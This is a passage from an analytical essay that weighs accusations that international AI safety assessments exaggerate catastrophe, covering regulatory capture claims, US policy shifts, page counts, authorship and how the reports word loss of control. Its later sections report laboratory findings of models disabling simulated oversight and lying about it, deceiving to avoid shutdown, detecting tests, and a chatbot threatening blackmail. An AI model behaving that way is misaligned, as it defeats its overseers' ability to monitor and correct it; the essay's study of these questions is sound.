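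This argument is about what regulation will do, not whether AI is dangerous. Andreessen says that it applies "even when the Baptists are right". He also writes that it isn't enough to "identify the actors and impugn their motives", but he then impugns their motives at some length. He says that AI safety experts are "paid to be doomers" and that their movement reminds him of California's cults. His accusation that universities pay people to attack AI links to a Stanford project, but Jacobs points out that the project found many benefits as well as some causes for concern.

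The essay predates the international assessments. It mainly targeted a movement that Andreessen described by its most extreme demands, including airstrikes on data centres. By July 2023 he was repeating the Prohibition comparison on a podcast that his own firm sponsored (Fortune, 2023). That October, Ng similarly accused some large technology companies of stoking fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI.

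David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's AI adviser, accused the AI company Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He held it mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Sacks was talking about one company and some state laws, although the first full International AI Safety Report had been out for nearly nine months.

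Regulatory capture certainly happens, but whether a particular AI rule would cause it depends on what the rule requires. An expensive licence that every developer had to buy would hurt newcomers most. A rule covering only models trained with an enormous amount of computing power would fall mainly on the companies that Andreessen calls Bootleggers. His argument is a good reason to read each bill closely, but not to reject them all.

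The charge of regulatory capture is hard to apply to the assessments, because their writers are not allowed to propose rules. It is most relevant to their statements about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The UN Panel's judgement that developers have almost no ability to prevent misuse of such models will please companies that keep their own weights secret. Bengio's essay gives two reasons for concern: attackers can get around an open model's safeguards more easily, and its developer cannot fix copies already downloaded. Both points are true regardless of who profits from them. Bengio also thought in 2024 that open release might still be doing more good than harm. To show capture, a critic would need to show that an assessment had exaggerated the dangers of open models or left out their benefits, which Andreessen and Sacks have not tried to do.

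The most serious omission in Bengio's essay is a section on regulatory capture. He makes a similar accusation against accelerationists, writing that their arguments often come from "extremely rich individuals and corporate tech lobbies". He suggests that regulators could rely on competing non-profits to test models, and that governments could require AI companies to put independent scientists and civil society on their boards. These ideas are sensible, but someone worried about capture will ask who would stop the companies from influencing the testers and choosing friendly board members.

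He also uses the argument about interests to appeal to AI ethics researchers, some of whom had asked him to stop talking about catastrophe because it took attention away from present harms. He says that these researchers and the people warning of catastrophe both want public oversight of AI, and that their quarrel helps the lobbyists who want none. He adds that people rarely tell climate campaigners to be quiet for the sake of child labourers. The comparison is a little weak, since the same few officials often handle every kind of AI risk and have limited time. Researchers can measure whether one topic crowds out the other.

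### What does caution cost?

US Vice President JD Vance did not mention the first full report when he spoke at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, less than two weeks after it came out. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not about AI safety, "the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry". In a line that became famous, he said that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*).

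Vance was more moderate than that line suggests. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), a friendly commentary, quotes Vance's assurance that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window". He also made the argument about interests, saying that restrictions would "unfairly benefit incumbents". His evidence on costs came from other areas of law. He said that the EU's data protection rules burden small firms with endless compliance costs, and that some firms block European users instead. This evidence is relevant to how governments write rules, but it doesn't show that any AI safety rule has imposed costs.

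The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, welcomed Vance's speech. Richards (2025), a director there, called it a "much-needed paradigm shift" after earlier summits in Britain and South Korea had focused on safety. This comment relates more directly to the assessments than anything Vance said, because the International AI Safety Report grew out of those summits.

Andreessen described the human toll more vividly in an October 2023 manifesto. He wrote that AI "can save lives — if we let it" and could fix causes of death from car crashes to pandemics. He then listed "existential risk" as one of the names for what he called a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) said he would have made a powerful argument if he had stopped before the list, which seems fair.

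Bengio accepts that delay has downsides, but argues that a rational decision has to weigh them against the risks. He says it may be worth finding a cure for cancer "a bit later" if the alternative is a chance that everyone dies. He gives no numbers, but a rough example shows what the disagreement depends on. About 60 million people die each year, and roughly 8 billion are alive. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent one death in ten, and that safety work delays it by a year. The delay then results in 6 million more deaths. To make up for them, the safety work must reduce the probability of human extinction by 6 million divided by 8 billion, or about 0.075 percentage points, counting only people alive today.

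If the risk is anywhere near 5%, a year of good safety research could plausibly achieve that reduction. LeCun would say there is hardly any risk to reduce. Vance's allies might say that if America waits, China will build the same system anyway, so waiting wouldn't reduce the risk. The cost argument therefore works only for someone who already thinks the danger is very small or that caution won't reduce it.

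Bengio argues that an AI out of control would endanger every country, so the American and Chinese governments both have a reason to invest in safety. He also argues that the world has the resources to pursue both safety research and faster progress. He acknowledges that a treaty would need verification and that software is easy to hide. He hopes that controls built into advanced chips could help, but says they might fail if training became vastly cheaper. He also worries that leaders will respond to the familiar danger of a rival's supremacy and dismiss loss of control as speculative. This is a decent case that both countries would gain from joint restraint, but it does much less to persuade an American who expects China to cheat.

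The argument that moving slowly has downsides does support one criticism of the International AI Safety Report. The report assesses risks, so a minister who reads nothing else will learn a lot about the dangers of moving fast and little about what is lost by moving slowly. Governments chose that scope, and they have plenty of other advisers on growth. One might have expected a government that objected mainly to one-sidedness to prefer the UN Panel, which has a mandate to assess opportunities as well.

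### From speeches to votes

The United States backed the International AI Safety Report at Bletchley and nominated an expert to advise on the 2025 edition. Trump took office nine days before that edition came out.

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House complained that "too many" international efforts on AI had "advocated for burdensome regulations", and criticised vague codes of conduct that "promote cultural agendas" (quoted in Kraus, 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*). By then the government had renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and given it the extra job of guarding against unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology.

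Kraus explains that part of the hostility comes from a belief among some Republicans that "AI safety" is a euphemism for left-wing social policy. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, accused an AI policy non-profit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" in line with "Biden-era censorship around race and gender". AI ethics researchers complain of nearly the opposite, that people who talk about AI safety neglect race and gender.

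Kraus attributes only part of the change to Trump. France joined Germany and Italy in opposing rules for general-purpose AI in late 2023, a year before the American election. Mistral, a French company, had recently become a serious AI developer, and one of its co-founders, a former minister, warned that compliance costs could put it out of business. So the cost argument had powerful supporters in Europe before it became American policy.

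In February 2026 the United States declined to back the second full report. Bengio confirmed this and said that American officials had commented on earlier drafts. The Department of Commerce did not answer a request for an explanation, so it is not publicly known whether the government disliked the text. It may have been withdrawing from international agreements more generally, since it had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before. The United States withheld its support even though the 2026 edition had dropped bias, one of the topics most likely to annoy the administration.

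The United States voted against appointing the UN Panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026. The General Assembly had created the panel without a vote in August 2025, but the United States requested one on the appointments. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* gives the result as 117 in favour and 2 against, with 2 abstentions. Only Paraguay joined the United States, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Newsday reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

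The American speaker, Lauren Lovelace, gave sovereignty as a reason. She called the panel and a related forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition. Like the complaint about transparency, these objections concern the process, and she did not accuse the panel of alarmism.

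The worry about regulation doesn't fit the panel very well. Its co-chairs declined to recommend policies when it reported in July. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), they thought that doing so would politicise the panel's work. The worry fits the Global Dialogue better, since governments go there to discuss what to do. The United States took part in the Dialogue anyway, sending a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption, growth and liberty.

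The administration has also taken some of the dangers seriously at home. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order doesn't say what the government would test for. The order is mostly about cybersecurity, which is a separate risk from an AI takeover. Still, seeking early access suggests that officials think powerful models could be dangerous.

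### The hoax and the backlash

The argument became much more prominent in September 2026. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee, resigned in a series of Twitter posts that drew more than 170 million views. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, citing the attack on Hugging Face and AI's growing ability to build its own successors. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed.

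Trump answered on 14 September that "AI taking over the World" and "destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) also quotes his claim that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, notes that Trump put the idea in the same category as climate change and his impeachments. The same day, Trump phoned Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, on stage at a conference and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over". Huang has also called the risks overblown. Trump attacked the executives, the Democrats and unnamed conspirators, but his quoted remarks don't mention a scientific assessment.

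Trump's posts contain no technical argument, and they are hard to reconcile with some of his other claims. He boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, which suggests that there was something to stop. He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks and Andreessen's explanation is that the executives expect regulation to make them richer. Both complaints can be true of the same rules only if the executives have badly misjudged their own interests. If the rules would ruin them, their warnings go against their interests, which makes the warnings more believable.

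Sacks described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop" tied to the coming elections and to competition from open-source AI. Tyler Johnston founded the Midas Project, which campaigns for AI companies to keep their safety promises. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), he searched Twitter by keyword, gathered more than 10,000 posts with the help of AI tools, and picked out dozens of accounts behind the backlash. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR (an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities), and arguing that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary.

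Each line of attack began before September and became much more common after Coxon resigned. Johnston found that an overlapping set of accounts with ties to the AI industry or the White House had written or amplified much of the material. These accounts included Andreessen's firm, the political groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, and the podcast that Sacks co-hosted. He also found active critics with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who dismiss safety fears as industry hype.

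The analysis is good evidence that people with a financial interest helped spread the backlash, but weaker evidence of a coordinated campaign. Coxon's posts were major news, so a burst of hostile replies would be likely even if the critics never spoke to one another. Johnston searched for accounts that were pushing the message, mainly on one social network, and that method can't show what share of all skeptics have industry ties. He is also a participant in the dispute and had reason to prefer this conclusion, though he acknowledges that well-funded groups are promoting the warnings too and says that any powerful interest group deserves skepticism. The attacks he describes were on a movement, a testing organisation and proposed laws, so they are little evidence of what critics think of the international assessments.

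### Why motives don't settle it

Johnston writes that the accusation of running a paid campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". If he is right, Andreessen's firm profits when governments leave start-ups alone, Nvidia profits when companies buy more chips, Anthropic may profit from rules that it can afford and others can't, and many safety groups depend on a few wealthy donors. These interests don't settle whether a language model can help to make a biological weapon, because having a stake in a claim doesn't make it true or false.

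Motives matter when people have to take someone's word. If a company says that its unpublished tests revealed an alarming ability, or that they revealed none, a reader should ask what it stands to gain. Once the company publishes its method and other people can repeat the test, its motives matter much less. One reason for governments to commission assessments is that a minister can't rerun the experiments and shouldn't have to choose between Sacks's account of AI and Amodei's.

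China backed the 2026 International AI Safety Report and the United States did not, but neither decision changes the strength of the evidence for the report's findings, such as those about AI and virology.

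## How much space do the reports give to catastrophe, and how do they word it?

In the 2025 International AI Safety Report, the longest section on any single risk is about the environment, at 11 pages, while the section on loss of control has 10. In the 2026 edition, loss of control has the longest section and the environment has none. Page counts are a fair first test of the charge that the reports overweight speculative catastrophe, but the wording matters more, because a page about human extinction may consist largely of reasons to doubt it.

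### Counting the pages

The figures below come from the tables of contents in Bengio (2025) and Bengio and colleagues (2026). Each section runs from its first page to the page before the next section starts, and the total covers the whole chapter on risks, including its opening page.

| Subject | Pages in 2025 | Pages in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 10 | 8 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 9 | 7 |
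| Cyberattacks | 7 | 7 |
| Fake content and crime | 5 | 5 |
| Manipulation | 5 | 7 |
| Unreliable systems | 4 | 5 |
| Jobs | 9 | 5 |
| Human autonomy | No section | 7 |
| Bias | 8 | No section |
| Environment | 11 | No section |
| Privacy | 5 | No section |
| Copyright | 5 | No section |
| Global research divide and market concentration | 9 | No section |
| Open-weight models | 8 | In another chapter |
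| Opening page | 1 | 1 |
| Whole chapter | 96 | 52 |

Which of these subjects count as catastrophe is a matter of judgement. Loss of control alone takes up about 10% of the risk chapter in 2025 and 15% in 2026. Adding biological and chemical weapons raises the share to 20% and 29%, and adding cyberattacks as well raises it to 27% and 42%. Even on the widest count, more than half of the 2026 chapter is about other subjects, such as fraud, manipulation, jobs and people's ability to make their own decisions.

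The true share probably lies between the widest and narrowest counts. The widest includes AI-assisted hacking, much of which is ordinary crime, and the narrowest misses severe risks discussed outside their own sections. The chapter on risk management, for example, covers tests for dangerous abilities and companies' plans for dealing with them.

The share depends as much on the total chosen as on the subjects counted. If the total is everything from the introduction to the page before the conclusion, loss of control takes up 5% of the 2025 report and 6% of the 2026 report. A critic who cites 42% for the 2026 report and a defender who cites 6% can therefore both be correct.

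It is also unclear what share of their pages the reports should give to catastrophe. If space should be proportional to documented damage, loss of control deserves hardly any. If it should be proportional to expected harm, the answer depends on a probability that experts dispute. If it should depend on how much explanation a subject needs, loss of control may need more pages than fraud because it is unfamiliar and contested.

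A minister may read only the executive summary. The 2026 summary lists loss of control sixth of eight risks, after scams, manipulation, hacking, biological weapons and unreliable outputs. Its separate list of seven developments since the previous edition includes biological weapons and cyberattacks but doesn't mention loss of control by name. The order of the risks follows the report's categories and isn't a ranking, but someone trying to frighten people wouldn't arrange a summary this way.

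### Why the share rose

The sections on loss of control, biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks did not grow between the two editions. Together they shrank from 26 pages to 22, and their share rose because the rest of the chapter shrank faster. The 2026 writers dropped bias, the environment, privacy and copyright, which had taken up 29 pages. If those 29 pages had stayed, the severe risks would have filled 22 pages out of 81, or 27%, the same share as in 2025. (The writers also moved the section on open-weight models to another chapter. Without that section, the 2025 share would have been 30%.)

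Bengio wrote in the foreword to the 2026 edition that he and his colleagues had narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" after "extensive consultation", but he didn't say there whom they had consulted. The writers defend the change partly by citing their mandate. In the Bletchley Declaration, issued at the 2023 summit, governments singled out risks at the frontier of AI, including misuse, control and cybersecurity. They also recognised effects on human rights, fairness and privacy, but as broader matters. On this reading, the 2025 edition went beyond what governments had asked for and the 2026 edition returned to it. This is a good defence of the writers, but the critics' complaint would then apply to the governments.

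Bengio and colleagues also argue that their work is most useful on emerging risks, because governments find it hardest to decide what to do "where scientific understanding is thinnest". This is a sensible way to divide up the work, but choosing subjects partly because the evidence was thin makes the table of contents a poor guide to which harms science has established. The 2025 edition listed biased outputs and privacy violations among the harms that were "already well established", and neither has a section in the 2026 edition.

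The definition of an emerging risk, as one that arises at the frontier of AI capabilities, also doesn't fully explain which subjects stayed. Faked voices and intimate photographs did, although criminals don't need the most advanced model to make them. The environment was dropped, even though data centres use more electricity and water partly because companies keep training and running bigger frontier models.

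The writers' remaining reason is that other bodies, such as the UN Panel, could cover the broader concerns. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members only in the month that the 2026 edition came out. The panel's July report gave the environment one bullet point and an entry in a list of evidence gaps, compared with 11 pages in the 2025 edition. It gave discrimination a few short passages, compared with 8 pages. The panel plans a separate brief on AI and the environment, but for now the fullest treatment of either subject in these assessments is in the 2025 edition, which is long out of date.

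The change of scope therefore supports AI ethics researchers, who say that official assessments neglect present harms, more than it supports anyone who says that the reports exaggerate catastrophe. The 2026 edition didn't add pages about catastrophe, and it announces the narrower scope in its foreword and explains it in a footnote. But someone who reads only that edition will find that severe risks make up a much larger share of the risks it covers than they did in 2025, and no scientific discovery made in between explains the difference.

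### What the reports say about loss of control

The table compares how the two full editions and the UN Panel's report handle the points that matter most to sceptics, because page counts can't show whether a report presents an unlikely event as likely.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | AI operates outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control" | Regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible" | None |
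| Today's systems | "not capable of undermining human control" | "early signs" of relevant abilities, but not at dangerous levels | No statement |
| Expert opinion | Implausible, likely, or of modest likelihood but severe | Implausible, or likely enough to deserve attention | No statement |
| Sources for the view that it is implausible | None | Four | None |
| Extinction | Five mentions in the section | Two mentions in the section | No mention |
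| Probability | None | None | None |

The 2026 definition is a little stricter than the 2025 one, which helps keep ordinary misbehaviour out of the category. Both editions describe an early chatbot that told a user "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you". In 2026, Bengio and colleagues count this as misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what people intended, and say it is unclear whether such incidents foreshadow anything worse.

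They also break the danger down into conditions that would all have to hold:

1. AI systems gain the abilities they would need, such as evading oversight, carrying out long plans and stopping people from taking countermeasures.
2. The systems tend to use these abilities harmfully, either because somebody tells them to or because training has given them goals that nobody intended.
3. People deploy the systems where they have enough access and permission to do serious damage, for instance in an energy grid or a cloud computing service.

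This layout helps sceptics see exactly where they can object. LeCun's doubts about language models concern the abilities, while Andreessen's toaster argument concerns the tendency to use them. Someone who accepts the first two conditions can still think that companies will have the sense to restrict access.

Both editions are reassuring about the abilities of current systems. The 2025 edition says experts agree that existing AI poses no "meaningful risk of active loss of control", and reports only "modest" progress in the relevant abilities since the interim report of May 2024. The 2026 edition no longer appeals to a consensus, but it gives more detail. It says that AI agents fail at longer tasks, lose track of their progress and often can't adapt to unexpected obstacles, and that models can't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power for copies of themselves. It concludes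 that combining all the necessary abilities in the real world "is beyond current systems". That judgement applies to the AI of late 2025 and may no longer hold.

The 2026 report also describes laboratory results without exaggeration, whatever the quality of the experiments. It describes models that switched off simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it, but it includes a detail an alarmist would have left out, which is that the researchers had told the models to achieve a goal "at all costs". It also replaces the earlier term "scheming" with "oversight evasion" in its list of dangerous abilities.

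### Where the sceptics are missing

Both editions acknowledge that experts disagree, and the 2025 edition calls the probability of loss of control "particularly contested". It describes three camps. The 2026 edition reduces these to two, one of which considers such scenarios "sufficiently likely that they merit attention". That phrase doesn't indicate how likely these experts think the scenarios are, since somebody could believe they merit attention at a probability of 0.1% or 50%.

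More seriously, the paragraph on loss of control in the 2026 executive summary no longer mentions that experts disagree. The 2025 version called the scenarios "hypothetical" and said that some experts considered them implausible. The 2026 version says that current systems lack the necessary abilities but are improving, and that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. A minister who reads only the newer summary won't learn that some experts don't expect any of this to end in loss of control.

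The 2025 report attributes the view that loss of control is implausible only to "some" and cites nobody who holds it. But it names three pioneers of computing who worried about losing control, Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. It also quotes a statement on the risk of extinction signed by several hundred researchers and developers, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

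The 2026 report does better, giving the sceptics' reasons in a sentence, that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. It cites four works for this view and six for the view that extinction is plausible. But the four are an odd selection. Three appeared in ethics journals, and one of these, a philosophical analysis of popular arguments against existential risk, was co-written by Carina Prunkl, one of the report's two lead writers. The fourth is a survey of scepticism about AI risk, co-written by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has long warned that advanced AI may be uncontrollable. None of the four is by LeCun, Ng or Narayanan, and none gives the best technical case that the danger is remote.

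The 2026 section also leaves out some reasons for doubt that were in the 2025 one. For example, the 2025 section describes mathematical models that support Bengio's point that almost any goal gives a system a reason to resist control, then points out two weaknesses. The mathematical models assume that a system is equally likely to draw any lesson from its training, which is false, and they rely on the idea that an AI has "goals", which nobody can observe directly in general-purpose AI models. The 2026 section leaves out both the result and its weaknesses, so this omission doesn't favour either side.

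Other changes between the 2025 and 2026 reports do favour the more worried side. The 2025 report notes that losing control of an AI needn't be catastrophic, since computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. It acknowledges that researchers have described the routes from loss of control to catastrophe only "in broad strokes". It also describes the evidence on misalignment as mixed. More capable systems seem more likely to find behaviour that their training rewards by mistake, but training with human feedback has substantially reduced some kinds of misalignment, such as offensive outputs. The 2026 section keeps the point about more capable systems but omits the one about human feedback.

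The best evidence for alarmism in either edition is that the 2026 section omits sceptical findings the series had printed a year earlier. This evidence isn't very strong, because the 2026 section is shorter and had newer experiments to fit in. The section also cites a paper that likens research on AI "scheming" to the quest for ape language, though only to support a call for better methods. But critics accuse the writers of omitting sceptical findings, and here they can point to specific ones that were available.

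### Extinction without a number

Extinction gets less attention in the 2026 edition than in the 2025 one. Three of the five mentions occur in the 2025 passage on the consequences of losing control, which has no equivalent in the 2026 section. Both editions attribute the idea to "some experts", who "give credence to outcomes as severe as the marginalisation or extinction of humanity", and neither adopts it as its own prediction.

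Neither edition gives a probability for loss of control or extinction. The 2026 writers don't object to numbers in general, since they worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on forecasts of AI's capabilities. Their report cites a survey of thousands of AI researchers to show that experts disagree about the risk, but gives none of the survey's estimates there. But Bengio quoted the survey median of 5% in his own essay.

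A sceptic could complain that without a stated probability, readers can imagine whatever one they like. The IPCC has a fixed scale, on which "likely" means a chance of at least 66%. The sections on loss of control have no such scale, so one reader of the 2025 edition might take "modest-likelihood" to mean 1% and another 20%. But the easiest figure to include was the 5%, and putting it beside the word "extinction" would have been more frightening than anything in either section, so leaving it out was the cautious choice.

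The reports come closest to a forecast in two sentences of the 2025 edition. If AI progress is extremely rapid, the edition says, it is "impossible to rule out" that systems will acquire the abilities needed for loss of control within several years. If progress is not extremely rapid, it considers this unlikely. Without the second sentence, a minister would learn almost nothing from "impossible to rule out", because very few things about the future can be ruled out.

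### The UN Panel is blunter

The UN Panel's report has no section on loss of control. It discusses the subject only in a few short, scattered passages, but with fewer qualifications than Bengio's report. Security, infrastructure and the environment together get 3 of the 18 pages of findings by domain, and most of those 3 pages are about hacking.

The United Nations panel writes that as AI systems gain more agency, the risk of losing control of them "grows significantly". It doesn't say how large the risk is to begin with, so the risk could grow a great deal and still be tiny. The panel also reports that AI developers use AI to write most of their new code. It thinks the resulting speed-up makes loss of control more likely, because people will struggle to control systems that "might eventually outsmart humans". According to the executive summary, the gap between AI's abilities and people's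 methods for managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

None of these statements is plainly wrong, but the panel never defines loss of control, never says whether today's systems could bring it about and never mentions that experts disagree about it. These omissions are hard to excuse, because the panel describes its mandate as documenting "international scientific consensus and disagreements". It documents disagreement well on economics, setting out forecasts that range from AI adding less than 1% to productivity over ten years to a scenario in which output rises tenfold and wages fall sharply. In its list of evidence gaps, the panel admits that the extent of the risk from biological weapons is "poorly understood", but the list has no entry for loss of control.

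The panel is also less careful than the 2026 writers about laboratory results. It says in the body of its report that deception is "increasingly observed in practice" and cites the models that lied to avoid being shut down, without explaining how researchers set up the tests. The executive summary does say that the similar behaviour it describes took place in laboratories.

The panel also writes that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will obey their instructions. In a United Nations (2026) press release, Bengio similarly said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm. Taken literally, this is true of nearly everything, since nobody can guarantee that a new bridge will never fall down. A more generous reading is that bridge engineers can estimate how often bridges fail, but AI developers can't do the same for their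 systems. That would be worth telling governments, and it would have been better to say it directly.

The panel had excuses, since it wrote quickly, covered seven domains and called the result preliminary. It may also have been less sure than Bengio's writers were a few months earlier that current systems were harmless in this respect. If so, it should have told its readers, because that change of view would have been among the report's most important findings. The panel's report is the most restrained of all in one respect, since it doesn't mention human extinction. Ressa's remark about "our species" isn't in the text the members approved.

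### Is the evidence dilemma neutral?

All three reports describe an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly and evidence about its effects arrives slowly, so governments must choose between acting on weak evidence and waiting for better evidence while the danger grows. This might be a neutral description of a hard choice or a polite way of telling governments to act now, which the reports aren't allowed to do.

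The space given to catastrophe and the way it is worded depend on the version. In 2025, Bengio and his colleagues wrote that early measures "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", while waiting could leave society unprepared or even "make mitigation impossible". In this comparison, acting early wastes effort at worst, while waiting could lead to a disaster that nobody can stop. The comparison leaves out the damage that early measures can do, which is the accelerationists' main complaint.

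In 2026, Bengio and colleagues corrected much of this, and their wording of the dilemma is close to neutral. They say in the introduction that acting too early can produce "ineffective or even harmful interventions", and in the summary that it can entrench policies that don't work. "Entrench" is a useful word because the mistake of acting too early can also be hard to reverse, since governments seldom repeal a law as quickly as they pass one.

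The United Nations panel undid the correction by presenting only the danger of waiting in its executive summary. The summary says policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late". Later, the report mentions the problem of deciding "with insufficient scientific grounding", but it doesn't say what could go wrong if a government did. The United Nations press release also mentions only the danger of waiting, and in it Guterres urges leaders to act "without delay" because "the cost of waiting is rising". Guterres is a politician and may recommend what he likes, but the panel is supposed to leave recommendations to others.

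Even the balanced version may push readers towards caution when the subject is loss of control. To see why, suppose that a government is considering a measure now. It should adopt the measure if

*p × s × H > C*

where *p* is the probability that the danger is real, *H* is the harm it would do, *s* is the share of that harm which the measure would prevent if adopted now but not if adopted later, and *C* is everything the measure costs, including lost benefits. The evidence dilemma amounts to saying that *p* is uncertain and *s* may be large. For a harm that builds up slowly and that governments can correct, such as people relying too much on chatbots at work, *s* is fairly small, and waiting for better studies makes sense. For human extinction, *H* is enormous and nobody gets a second try. Even a small *p* can then justify an expensive measure.

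So the reports don't have to recommend anything. They can describe the dilemma, mention that some experts take extinction seriously, and leave readers to multiply its probability by its severity. Both editions come closest to making that calculation in the same sentence, which says that managing loss of control "could require substantial advance preparation despite existing uncertainties".

The reasoning may still be sound. If the danger is real and sudden, preparing early is right, and a report that hid this from governments would be biased in the other direction. But the dilemma doesn't help anyone tell a real danger from an imaginary one. Somebody could say the same about an invasion from space, where waiting for conclusive evidence would also leave society vulnerable. The case for acting early depends on how good the evidence for *p* is and on whether the proposed measure would work,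 because *s* is zero for a useless law no matter how early it passes.

Both editions include some caveats against careless use of the argument. The 2025 edition reminds policymakers to consider the costs of preparing and "the possibility that the risk will not materialise". The 2026 edition adds that keeping AI out of critical infrastructure may mean giving up its benefits there. The UN Panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" after discussing better tests, methods for examining models from the inside, and monitoring of AI after release. All of these would produce evidence sooner, and even a committed sceptic could support them.

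The choice between acting and waiting for "conclusive" evidence is also a little artificial, because few governments wait for conclusive evidence about anything. They have to decide how much evidence is enough given how burdensome a measure is, and a light measure such as accident reporting needs much less than a ban. The 2025 report reflects this by listing sensible thresholds for action among the questions that researchers most want to answer.

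They also describe two ways of easing the dilemma. A company can promise to add safeguards once there is new evidence of a risk, or a government can require developers to show that a model is safe before they release it. These have different defaults, though the writers mention them in consecutive clauses as if they were much the same. The promise lets a model go ahead unless somebody finds evidence of danger, while the requirement holds it back until the developer finds evidence of safety. For a risk as poorly understood as loss of control, either kind of evidence may take years to find.

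## Did the authors come from a narrow community?

Critics who say that the authors come from one community are attacking the process behind the reports, and the contributor lists are the best place to start checking that charge. Thirty people wrote the 2025 International AI Safety Report under Bengio, and six of them worked for institutes that focus on AI safety. In 2026, ten of the 33 writers did, a larger share but still a minority.

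### Counting the writers

Bengio printed an employer beside each writer's name in the 2025 edition, and Bengio and colleagues did the same in 2026. The table below sorts the writers by employer. It leaves out Bengio himself, the advisers and the government nominees, and it follows these rules:

- "University or research institute" includes public institutes such as Mila in Montreal, Inria in France and the Alan Turing Institute in Britain.
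- "Safety-focused institute" means an organisation outside the universities that works mainly on severe risks from advanced AI or on how to govern such AI.
- "Government" means a public agency that isn't mainly a research institute.
- "Other" covers general think tanks, other non-profits and people who called themselves independent.

The last column applies the same rules to the 40 short biographies in the UN's *Panel Members*, going by each member's main job.

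| Employer | 2025 writers | 2026 writers | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| University or research institute | 20 | 18 | 31 |
| Safety-focused institute | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Government | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Company | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Other | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 30 | 33 | 40 |

Four safety-focused institutes had writers in 2025. The KIRA Center and Epoch AI had two each, and the Centre for the Governance of AI and Concordia AI had one each. All four still had a writer in 2026, when five more institutes joined them. Forethought had two writers, and Apollo Research, SaferAI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Telic Research had one each.

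Some of these were easy to classify. Forethought introduces its newsletter with "How should we navigate explosive AI progress?", a question that assumes progress will be explosive, which many sceptics dispute. Others were borderline. Epoch AI mainly measures trends in AI, and sceptics use its data too. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience also works on other extreme risks, such as pandemics. Raymond Douglas of Telic Research and David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto co-wrote a 2025 paper on how people might gradually lose their influence to AI, but under the rules Douglas counts in the safety row and Duvenaud in the university row. Ben Garfinkel appears in the 2025 list under the University of Oxford, though he also directs the Centre for the Governance of AI. Stephen Clare, one of the two lead writers in 2026, is listed as "independent", which doesn't help to classify him.

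A strict count, which excludes Epoch AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Telic Research, places 4 of 30 writers in the narrow community in 2025 and 7 of 33 in 2026. A generous count, which includes all three as well as Garfinkel and the independents, places 8 there in 2025 and 12 in 2026. The share is therefore between 13% and 27% in 2025 and between 21% and 36% in 2026. It rises by roughly the same amount on both counts and stays below half.

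An employer is only a rough guide to a writer's views. Sam Manning works for the Centre for the Governance of AI, but he studies jobs. Stephen Casper, who wrote for both editions, works at MIT but does technical safety research. Counting writers by research topic would come closer to what the critics care about, and it would probably give a higher figure for both years, because several of the university writers work mainly on severe risks. But someone would have to decide which topics make a researcher part of the safety community, and a critic and a defender would decide differently.

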